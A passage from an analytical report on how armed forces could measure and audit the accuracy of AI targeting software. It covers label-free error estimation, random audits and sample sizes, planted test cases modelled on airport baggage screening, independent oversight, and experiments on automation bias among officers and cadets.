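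The mathematical guarantees assume that the rule linking inputs to true answers stays the same. A building that becomes a school without any visible change would break this assumption. Nguyen and colleagues also describe how the alarm can fail even when the rule stays the same. If the main model is poorly trained, its alternative versions may disagree as much on familiar cases as on new ones. The alarm is then about as unlikely to go off after a real decline as it is without one, and collecting more new cases doesn't help.

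### Agreement among imperfect sources

Statisticians have long used agreement between several sources to estimate how often each one is wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for cases where clinicians gave different answers about the same patients. It starts with a provisional answer for each patient, such as the majority view, and uses these to estimate each clinician's error rates. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable clinicians, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

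Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two diagnostic tests can be enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different base rates. The six unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the base rate in each population. The data also supply six independent figures, three from each population: how often both tests are positive, how often only the first is, and how often only the second is.

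Both methods assume that the sources' errors are independent given the true answer. Hui and Walter's method also requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations, which would be doubtful if one population came from a front line and the other from a city.

A small example shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three sources each classify the same 1,000 people as combatants or civilians, and nobody knows the truth. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each source is as likely to be wrong about a combatant as about a civilian. Let c be twice a source's accuracy minus one, so that c is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect source. If two sources make independent mistakes, then

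2 × agreement − 1 = c₁ × c₂

| Pair of sources | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video and informants | 74% | 0.48 |
| Drone video and intercepted calls | 66% | 0.32 |
| Informants and intercepted calls | 62% | 0.24 |

For the drone video, c² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so c is 0.8 and the accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the informants and 70% for the intercepted calls. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so one must also assume that the sources are generally better than chance.

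Later work extended the approach to software. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) proved that if classifiers make mistakes independently, simple algorithms give estimates that converge on their true accuracies as data accumulate. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints, such as the rule that an item cannot belong to two mutually exclusive classes. Their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy on four real datasets.

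### When two sources are really one

Intelligence sources often share an origin, which can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose two of the three sources are analysts who read the same intercepted calls, and the third is an independent network of informants. The calls point to the right answer for 70% of people, and each analyst correctly reports what the calls suggest 98% of the time. The informants are right about 80% of people.

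The analysts agree with each other on 96% of people, and each agrees with the informants on 61.5%. The formula treats the analysts' agreement as independent confirmation.

| Source | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each analyst | 98% | 69% |
| Informants | 62% | 80% |

The estimates rank the analysts above the informants, who are actually the better source. The 98% measures how consistently the analysts read the calls, not whether the calls were right. A force that relied on these estimates would side with the analysts whenever the two sources disagreed.

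Adding a third analyst who reads the same calls would not expose the problem. If all the sources relied on those calls, their answers would fit the independence assumption perfectly, but their errors would be measured against what the calls said instead of the truth. The same happens if an analyst confirms a software score using the intercept the score was based on.

A partial remedy is to record where each finding came from and treat findings with the same origin as one source. The origin can be difficult to trace, because an informant may be repeating a rumour that someone else mentioned on an intercepted call.

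### Is an alarm useful without an error rate?

Defenders of label-free methods can reply that a force doesn't need an exact error rate to benefit from a warning. Nguyen and colleagues present D3M as a way to prompt people to investigate or retrain a model. Li and colleagues describe MOVAL as an aid to deployment decisions, not a guarantee of safety.

The detection rates above give this reply some support. Suppose a system's performance declines in one week out of 20, and the alarm detects 69% of declines with a false alarm rate of 10%. After an alarm, the chance of a real decline rises from 5% to about 27%. That is enough to justify looking for true outcomes in that week's cases, but not to justify abandoning the system. After a week without an alarm, the chance falls to about 2%.

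These figures apply only to the kinds of decline the alarm can detect. In a simulated 12-week trial of their method, Leest and colleagues introduced five known data faults into the music service's records. The method's estimates were more accurate on average than those from reweighting alone, but they missed a sharp decline in week 8. That decline coincided with a near doubling of the cancellation rate and did not come from any of the five faults. The true outcomes arrived only after 37 days, so a company relying on the estimates would have discovered the problem more than a month late.

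The two-worlds argument also applies to an alarm based only on inputs and scores, because the alarm must go off in both worlds or in neither. An alarm can therefore give a force a reason to investigate, but the absence of an alarm is not a reason to trust the scores. In the earlier convoy example, models that agreed about the military columns would also agree about the civilian columns that look just like them, so D3M would raise no alarm while precision fell from 90% to 30%.

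## Random audits and planted test cases

Investigators need only ten true outcomes to distinguish world A, where 900 of the 1,000 people scored at 0.9 are combatants, from world B, where only 300 are. If they pick ten of the 1,000 at random and establish whether each is a combatant, they should find about nine combatants in world A and three in world B. If they conclude that they are in world A whenever they find seven or more, they will be wrong about 1% of the time in either world.

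Random audits work because the checked cases differ from the unchecked ones only by chance. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, investigators had checked 300 and found 270 right, so the overall precision could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. Suppose they draw 100 of the other 700 at random and find 70 right. The overall precision is then about 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 82%.

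### Designing a random audit

An audit of targeting software could follow these steps:

1. Save every file the software scores, with its score and the evidence behind it, before any officer sees it.
2. Draw a sample by lot, including files with low scores, and keep the list secret from the officers who decide on strikes.
3. Give the sampled files to reviewers without the scores.
4. Let the reviewers gather new evidence.
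5. Record each case as right, wrong or unresolved, and only then reveal its score.

A sample drawn before the decision includes the recommendations that officers later reject. In the earlier case of the officer with an informant's reports, it would estimate the precision of the whole batch (73%) rather than of the approved strikes alone (95%). Including low-scored files also helps hide the software's ratings, because reviewers who received only recommended targets would know that the software had flagged every one.

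Selecting cases early gives reviewers time to collect evidence that a strike might destroy. If they discover that a supposed barracks is a school, they should tell the commander at once. The case still counts as an error if the strike is cancelled, because the building was misidentified either way.

An audit has to do more than reread the same file, because the file may be outdated. Albergotti notes that at Minab, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

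A force could establish the truth about some targets by capturing them. Between April and June 2026, US forces struck at least 19 boats they suspected of smuggling drugs for designated terrorist organisations, killing an estimated 56 people, according to *Operation Southern Spear* (2026), by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the Department of War Office of Inspector General. Such strikes leave little evidence. Since October 2025, the Coast Guard has searched for survivors after ten of them, and nine of those searches found nobody. But the Coast Guard also carried out 25 drug interdictions between April and June, seizing nearly 21 tons of cocaine and detaining 45 suspects.

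Those seizures do not show how often the strikes hit smugglers, because the two operations are separate and may target different boats. If commanders randomly selected some of the boats intended for attack and had crews board them instead, they would learn what those boats carried. Proving that the people on board belonged to a particular organisation would be harder.

### Finding the missed targets

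Auditors can check some groups of files at a higher rate than others if they weight the results afterwards. For example, they might check one in ten high-scored files and one in a hundred low-scored ones.

| Score | Files | Audited | True targets in the audit | Estimated true targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 4,000 | 400 | 340 | 3,400 |
| Below 0.8 | 40,000 | 400 | 8 | 800 |

The precision of the high-scored group is about 85%. The software gave high scores to about 3,400 of 4,200 true targets, so its sensitivity is about 81%. Without the weights, the sensitivity would be calculated as 340 out of 348, or 98%. The other 800 or so true targets could not be found by auditing only recommended people, as was reportedly done for Lavender. The estimate of 800 is rough because it is based on only eight cases, and the true number could be anywhere from about 350 to 1,600.

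### How many cases?

For a simple random sample at 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected share correct and d is the margin of error. For a rate of 90% and a margin of 3 points, this gives 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² = 384.

| Margin around a 90% rate | Cases to audit |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 138 |
| 3 points | 384 |
| 2 points | 864 |
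| 1 point | 3,457 |

Once the total number of recommendations is large, it hardly affects how many need to be audited. About 384 cases are enough whether the software has made 20,000 recommendations or two million, so the share that needs auditing shrinks as the software produces more targets.

If auditors find no errors in n cases, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 cases. A system with a 1% error rate would make no mistakes in 300 cases only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049. Boarding twenty boats without a mistake would only show, with the same confidence, that the error rate is below about 14%.

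These numbers apply to one group at a time. Five regions and four types of target make 20 groups, so a single sample of 384 would give each about 19 cases, with a margin of about 13 points. A margin of 3 points in every group would take 7,680 cases, and a margin of 5 points would take about 2,760. A reliability diagram also needs enough cases at each score. A force that can't check that many cases could concentrate on groups where it expects problems, such as entries that nobody has verified for ten years.

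### Errors that the margin leaves out

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which cases are sampled. Suppose 80% of recommendations are right, and reviewers confirm 95% of the right ones but also half of the wrong ones. They will confirm 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% on average. With 384 cases the margin is about 3.5 points, so the interval would typically run from 82.5% to 89.5% and miss the true figure of 80%. With 10,000 cases it would typically narrow to about 85.3% to 86.7%, but its center would still be about 6 points too high.

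A clean result is even more sensitive to such errors. If reviewers detect only half of the wrong recommendations, finding no errors in 300 cases limits the true error rate to 2% instead of 1%. If they detect only a tenth, the limit is about 10%.

Some cases will remain unresolved, and dropping them would bring back the selective labels that the audit is meant to avoid. If reviewers judge 306 of 384 cases right and 38 wrong, and cannot resolve the other 40, the share correct in the sample is between about 80% and 90%. Auditors should report that range along with the sampling margin.

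### Monitoring with few true outcomes

One audit describes one period. To keep watch as conditions change, a force could combine a continuing trickle of audited cases with labels from a second model, which judges every recommendation. The basic formula is

error rate ≈ M + (T − A)

where M is the error rate according to the second model across all recommendations, A is its figure for the audited ones, and T is the true error rate among the audited ones. The term in brackets corrects the second model's bias.

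Suppose the second model flags 15% of 10,000 recommendations as wrong. Auditors check 200 at random and find 40 wrong, or 20%. The second model had flagged 30 of those 40 and four others, or 17% of the sample. The estimated error rate is 15% + (20% − 17%) = 18%, with a margin of about 3.7 points. The audited cases alone would give 20%, with a margin of about 5.5 points. The second model improves the estimate by showing that the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged cases than the full batch.

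Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, turn this estimate into an alarm:

1. Measure the error rate in normal conditions and calculate an upper limit for it.
2. At each later step, obtain a few true labels and many machine-made ones, and estimate the error rate as above.
3. Average the estimates from all the steps so far and calculate a lower limit for the true average.
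4. Raise an alarm if this lower limit exceeds the upper limit from normal conditions by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

The method also adjusts how much weight it gives the machine-made labels, using only data from earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however often anyone checks. Ordinary tests don't guarantee this. A force that ran an independent test every week at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nothing changed.

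The guarantee holds regardless of how good the second model is or how conditions shift, as long as the labelled cases at each step are a random sample of that step's cases and their labels are true. It would not hold for a force that used only its verified strikes as labelled cases, because those are not a random sample.

In the tests, each step had one true label and 15 machine-made ones. The table shows the step at which the error rate became excessive and when each method raised an alarm.

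| Task | Error rate becomes excessive | Alarm with both kinds of label | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | About 760 | About 800 |
| Answering increasingly hard questions | 280 | About 500 | About 530 |

A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm during the image test. Once the error rate became excessive, the combined method raised the alarm with about a fifth less delay in the first task and an eighth less in the second. These reductions are useful but modest, and the method still relies mostly on true outcomes. The alarm came earlier with more accurate labelling models, at about step 450 with the strongest compared with step 509 with the weakest. The mathematics also shows that a sufficiently poor model could delay the alarm.

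Two features would matter in war. Zhang and colleagues mostly allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make the alarm slower. Averaging over all past steps also makes a sudden change slower to show. If the software's error rate is 10% for 50 weeks and then rises to 40%, the running average takes another ten weeks to reach 15%. A force could start a new average whenever it moves to a new theatre, or use a test designed for sudden changes. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) presents one that needs true labels for only some cases.

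*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library that checks data in batches, such as a week's output. Its guarantee on false alarms is approximate and holds only if every batch has enough human labels, so a headquarters that resolves only two or three cases a week would have to combine several weeks of cases into one batch.

Late outcomes can also skew an audit, because easy cases tend to be resolved first. Suppose auditors draw 100 recommendations in March. By the end of April they have resolved 60, of which 57 were right, and by June they have resolved the other 40, of which 28 were right. Measured accuracy would fall from 95% in April to 85% in June. Auditors should therefore assign each result to the month of the recommendation and, until the batch is complete, report the lowest and highest accuracy still possible. In April, these would have been 57%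 and 97%.

### Threat images at airports

Auditors also need to know how often reviewers miss errors, and planted test cases can help measure this. Airports have long used a technique called threat image projection, which inserts recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that real threats are so rare that security officers become less likely to notice one. Planted images make threats more common. They typically appear in 1% to 4% of bags, and the system tells officers immediately whether they have found one.

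The best evidence on how well planted images measure performance comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. It analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Each officer needed to see about 100 images for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between officers, provided that the average detection rate was below 90%. For 90% of the variation to reflect real differences, each needed to see between 357 and 728 images, depending on the period. The scores became less informative over the years as nearly all officers came to do well, perhaps partly because they had learned to recognise the images.

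Buser and colleagues then compared officers' scores on planted images with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images, so an officer who finds 90% of planted images may not find 90% of real threats.

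Some planted images are easier to detect because they look artificial. In the 2022 study, officers judged that 34% of 600 images contained a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying openly on a small purse. The proportion was 65% for items projected onto loose belongings in a tray and 8% for items projected inside bags. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports an experiment with 83 officers in which badly aligned images were easier to detect. The effect was small, since removing those images would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

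### Planted errors in targeting

A force could insert false recommendations into an officer's queue, such as a clinic whose file makes it look like a command post, and count how many the officer rejects. It should also plant sound recommendations, since an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Planted images in airport baggage screening usually lead to nothing worse than a second look at a bag, but a planted target could lead to a strike. The system would therefore need a technical block that makes it impossible to send a planted target's coordinates to a weapon, and officers would need to be told it was a test as soon as they had decided.

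Planted cases directly measure the reviewers, but they can also help to estimate the software's precision. Let p be the precision before review, s the share of planted errors that officers reject, and f the share of planted sound cases that they reject. Then

share of real recommendations rejected = (1 − p) × s + p × f.

If officers reject 60% of planted errors, 5% of planted sound cases and 16% of real recommendations, the precision of the real recommendations is 80%. The calculation should count only rejections for mistaken identity, not those made to protect bystanders.

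The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. If officers would reject only 40% of real errors, the same figures imply a precision of about 69%. The airport results suggest that this assumption is likely to be wrong, so estimates based on planted cases will probably be too favourable. Testers also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Before Minab, a tester might have planted a false building but not a real school still listed as military in its official file.

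A low workload can also limit how quickly test cases accumulate. The officer described earlier, who handles 240 recommendations in a shift, would see about seven planted cases a day at a rate of 3%, and would reach 100 in about two weeks. An officer who handles ten a day would need almost a year at the same rate.

### Trials without action and replays

New software can run alongside existing methods with its output sealed, so its recommendations cannot influence officers or cause strikes that destroy the evidence. Auditors still have to establish the truth for a sample of cases.

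Auditors can save effort when comparing two versions of the software by checking only the cases where they disagree. Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 600 of 10,000 people. Auditors check 200 of the 600 at random and find that the new version is right in 130 cases and the old one in 70. The new version's accuracy is then higher by about 6% × (65% − 35%) = 1.8 percentage points. This doesn't reveal the accuracy of either version, because both may be wrong where they agree. A sealed trial also doesn't show how an enemy would adapt once strikes began.

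A force can also test its current software on old cases, by running it on the data that were available before a past strike and checking whether it repeats a mistake that later came to light. Minab and El Buur would both be suitable. The testers must remove everything learned afterwards, which may be difficult if the software includes a language model whose training data contained news about the strike. A replay can show whether a particular safeguard works. The share of replayed cases that the software gets right is not an estimate of its precision in use, because cases with known outcomes are a selected group that includes many notorious errors.

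### Who could audit secret results?

Internal testers have the necessary clearances and know the data, but they work for the organisation whose performance they judge. KEYT, a US television station, reports that General Jeffrey Kruse was dismissed as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after press coverage of an agency analysis that undermined President Trump's descriptions of effectiveness. Even if the analysis was not the reason, other assessors may hesitate to deliver unwelcome results.

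Inspectors general are more independent and already have access to secret operations. One of them must lead oversight of any designated overseas operation that lasts more than 60 days, according to USAID OIG's press release on the war with Iran, *Inspectors General Initiate Coordinated Oversight for Operation Epic Fury*. The Pentagon's inspector general has given a classified report on another, secret operation to the defence secretary, other agencies and congressional committees, according to the Department of War OIG's *Overseas Contingency Operations*. An audit of targeting scores could go to the same readers.

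So far, these offices have mostly examined other questions. The first report on the Iran war, the Department of War OIG's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), has main chapters on the mission and its resources, US losses, and diplomatic and economic activity. The inspector general is also evaluating whether forces in Latin America followed the six phases of the targeting cycle. Staff could complete every phase correctly and still attack a fishing boat, so following the process does not show that the targets were right.

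Legislators may not get the results they demand. In July 2026, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release its findings on the Minab school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). KEYT reported that they had not seen the investigators' report despite repeated demands.

Outsiders with security clearances, such as university statisticians working inside a secure building, would have skills that inspectors and legislators may lack. But the force controls their clearances and could withdraw them. In a sensible division of the work, the inspector general would draw the sample and keep the list, outsiders would judge the cases, and a congressional committee would receive the results on a date fixed in advance. This would prevent the force from quietly replacing awkward cases or abandoning the audit halfway.

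### What could a force publish?

A force could publish the audit's protocol and, for each range of scores, the number of recommendations, the number audited, and how many were right, wrong or unresolved. It could also publish how often reviewers caught planted errors. None of this requires disclosing a name, a place or an intercepted call. The force would need to merge very small groups, because a row with a single case might reveal which case it was.

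The Pentagon already publishes some totals from secret work. The Department of War (2026) issues an annual report on civilian casualties from US operations. Its inspector general publishes a count of boats struck, compiled from official statements, even though the operation's mission statement is classified. In May 2026 the same office released a redacted evaluation of the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm (Department of War OIG, 2026). The Pentagon could also state how many strikes each year began with a software recommendation, which would reduce the obstacle Shabibi met in Somalia.

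### Cost, delay and leaks

Commanders can object that analysts are too busy to investigate targets for statistical purposes. If each case took 40 hours, an audit of 384 cases would take about 15,400 hours, or a year's work for eight or nine people. At an assumed $250,000 per person, the audit would cost about $2.1 million. The inspector general reports that the Pentagon estimated the cost of munitions used against Iran at $22.3 billion by late June 2026, about ten thousand times as much.

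The shortage of suitable staff is a more serious obstacle than money. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had about 40 people in January 2025 and then lost around two thirds of them, according to the Department of War (2026). An audit of this size would occupy most of the remaining staff. The Intercept (2026) quotes Democratic lawmakers who argue that such cuts have left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties on civilian harm.

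Delay is a weaker objection, because an audit need not hold up every strike. A sample of 384 from the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would be about 3% of them, and reviewers could start work while officers were still deciding. Exempting urgent targets would leave out the cases that officers have the least time to check, and the audit's results would not apply to them. Reviewers could instead preserve the available evidence on urgent targets and continue the review after the strike.

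The risk of leaks depends on what the auditors do. Reading existing files inside a secure building adds a few more people who know the secrets. Gathering new evidence is riskier, since a drone overhead or an informant's questions could warn the target, and the questions could also expose the informant. Auditors could use only methods the target is unlikely to notice and leave some cases unresolved. This would widen the bounds, but the force would know by how much.

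## How people respond to the recommendations

Planted test cases can show how many errors an officer catches, but not why the officer misses the rest. Researchers have begun to study this in experiments with soldiers, cadets and members of the public. Their results are relevant to calibration because whether a score is accurate or too high matters only if people rely on it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

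Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a civilian whom the software has marked as a combatant. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, an officer might not check whether a building is a clinic, assuming the software would have flagged it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice more often than its reliability warrants.

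Both definitions depend on how reliable the advice is. Following a machine's advice nine times out of ten is reckless if the advice is usually wrong and cautious if it is almost always right, so how often people follow advice can't show bias by itself. The same officer can also make both mistakes. In the earlier vehicle example, an officer who took every score of 90% at face value would trust the software slightly too little for vehicles in the open and far too much for those under cover.

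Two military disasters are often cited as examples of these opposite failures. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. In 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries killed three people in friendly aircraft in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents partly to failures in the automated systems that tracked aircraft and told friends from enemies, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

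An order to trust the machine might have saved the airliner shot down by the Vincennes, but it would have made accidents like the Patriot ones more likely. The two cases do not show which failure is more common, since crews who rightly accept or reject a machine's output are rarely reported on. It is also unclear how much the Vincennes crew distrusted the computer. People under stress can misread or overlook a display, and in that case a clearer screen would help more than greater trust.

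### How much does an approval add?

Armed forces often present an officer's approval as a second opinion on the software's recommendation. How much it adds depends on whether the officer approves right recommendations more often than wrong ones:

odds after approval = odds before × (share of right ones approved / share of wrong ones approved)

The table applies this to three reviewers who each receive 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

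| Reviewer | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |
| Rejects half, regardless of the evidence | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80% |
| Checks each case against new evidence | 76 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 90% |

Precision stays at 80% whether a reviewer approves every recommendation or rejects half of them out of general distrust, but rejecting half also loses 40 valid targets. Only a reviewer who looks at new evidence improves the list, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove that the review was careful.

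Like the post-strike assessors described earlier, an officer who has seen the software's score, or relies on the same intercept as the software, does not give an independent opinion. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* adds that AI systems can affect what commanders see and how quickly they act, as well as their judgement. If senior leaders do not know whether a finding came from software or an analyst, as the NZ Herald reports of Israel, they may count the software's output and the officer's approval of it as two sources.

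Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply placing a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The arithmetic supports this, but it also shows a reviewer can help. A force has to test its own reviewers to find out whether they do.

### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment of this kind, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, among them the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, in which they learned at once whether they were right, each person played ten rounds:

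1. The participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.
2. An adviser, described as either a human analyst or an algorithm, gave an answer. The participant read that this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, or was still going through it.
3. The participant kept the first answer or switched to the other one.

In some rounds no advice arrived and the first answer stood. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

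People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The rate depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of switching after an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most.

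Horowitz and Kahn interpret this curve as slight aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and balanced judgement among people who know a lot. The switching rates alone do not establish this, because the people with the most background switched least, which could also be aversion. The share of switches that corrected a mistake is better evidence. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. But three quarters of all participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, so the upper end of the curve is based on relatively few people.

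Self-confidence also affected how often people switched their answers. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after an algorithm's advice, compared with 18% for people who got every round right. The exception was a human analyst described as well tested, whom people followed about 24% of the time regardless of how well they had done in practice. When the adviser was still in training, people followed an algorithm more readily than a human.

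The researchers randomised both the description of the adviser's training and whether the advice was right, so the two were unrelated. Participants could not know this, and in ordinary life it is reasonable to give more weight to a well-tested adviser. An unchecked confidence score on a targeting screen can similarly change what an officer does, even if recommendations with high scores are right no more often than those with low ones.

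### Are West Point cadets harder to mislead?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed it. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

The study's main result is that cadets were less than half as likely to follow an algorithm's wrong advice. Several of the study's rates are easy to confuse, so the table lists what each one measures. "Easy rounds" are those in which the picture showed enough for a participant to work out the right answer.

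| What the rate counts | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switches, as a share of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Switches to a wrong answer, as a share of all easy rounds with an algorithm | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switches to a wrong answer, as a share of easy rounds in which the algorithm was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Right advice that led to no switch, as a share of all easy rounds with an algorithm | 45.1% | 44.4% |

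The rates of 9.0% and 3.9% look low because about half the rounds they cover had correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. The estimates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets are more useful because they cover only the rounds in which a person could follow wrong advice. Their 95% confidence intervals, 15.0% to 21.3% and 4.4% to 12.1%, do not overlap.

Elsewhere in the paper, Kahn and colleagues give switching rates of 11.6% for the public and 6.5% for the cadets, about half of those in the table, without explaining the difference. In both sets of figures, cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public. The adviser's description also affected cadets more. In the lower set of figures, cadets switched 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from one still in training, while the public switched 11.7% and 11.4% of the time. Whether the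 adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response to these descriptions as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be true if the descriptions were accurate, but here they did not predict which advice was right. Officers who take stated confidence seriously will do well with a calibrated system, but if the scores are inflated, they may do worse than officers who pay little attention to them. Checking the scores is therefore more important when officers have been trained well in using them.

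The figures for algorithm aversion are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count a round as algorithm aversion whenever the algorithm was right and the participant did not switch to its answer, and they report that this was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the public's total of 1,592 rounds is about equal to the number of easy rounds with an algorithm's advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the algorithm and had no reason to switch.

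Suppose an algorithm gives correct advice to 100 cadets. Of these, 77 had already answered correctly and keep their answers. Of the 23 who were wrong, 11 switch and 12 do not. Only those 12 ignored advice that would have helped, but 89 of the 100 did not switch. If the study counted all 89 as showing aversion, its figures cannot show that aversion was equally common in the two groups or more common than automation bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

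### What could explain the difference?

The cadets did better than the public even after the statistical model controlled for practice scores, so skill as measured in practice does not fully explain the difference. Still, some of what the study counts as automation bias in the public may have been a sensible response to a task they found hard. Their practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and somebody who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

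Wrong advice can mislead only people who began with the right answer, so more skilled people have more chances to be misled. The cadets made fewer switches from right to wrong answers than the public did, even though they would have had more chances to make them if they were better in the main rounds as well as in practice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets more discerning, though they say they cannot prove it. The evidence for the AI part of this explanation is weak, because neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted automation bias once the model accounted for which group a person belonged to. Students who choose and get into a military academy may also differ from other students in ways the study did not measure.

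Another difference is that the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had much experience of chatbots and their mistakes, and the cadets took it in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but people may still have changed in how readily they accept a machine's advice. Surveying the public again alongside the next group of cadets would settle this at little cost.

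Even if training explains the whole difference, cadets may differ from the people who review targets. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz says the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today.

### A replica of a real targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the Israeli researchers Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech, came closer to the real task. They built a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They wanted to know whether people would defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

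*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The study's abstract, quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), describes the result as strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

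This study usefully challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. Its participants were military personnel, the sample was large and the screen resembled a real one. But it measured how willing participants were to approve recommendations, which does not show which decisions were correct.

Comparing how often personnel approve identical strikes recommended by human analysts and by software can show which source they trust more, but not whether they trust either one the right amount. Suppose they approve 70% of the strikes when analysts recommend them and 60% when software does. If the software is right 90% of the time and the analysts 80%, the personnel are wrong to prefer the analysts, which is algorithm aversion. If the software is right only 50% of the time, their greater caution toward it is justified, and they may still be approving too many of its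 recommendations.

The finding about detailed information has the same limitation. Better explanations would help if they led people to approve more of the right recommendations and reject more of the wrong ones. If approvals of both kinds rose equally, the explanations would only have made people more compliant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that overly simple or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An experiment could distinguish these outcomes by using past cases in which investigators later established the truth.

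Attitudes unrelated to a target's identity may also affect approvals. A reader who summarised the Israeli study in a comment on Schneier's post says that vengefulness towards the adversary was associated with more approvals. If so, a reviewer's mood could change the number of strikes even with the same software and evidence.

### Labels that made little difference

An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, comes closer to measuring whether people made the right decision. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) asked trainee officers to imagine they were gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, in which a person appeared and eventually took out a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. Participants could shoot by clicking a mouse. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some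 an incorrect one and some none.

In the first round, with 54 participants, the labels had no significant effect. The researchers thought the pictures might have been too clear for the labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred the images for a second round with 27 new participants. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

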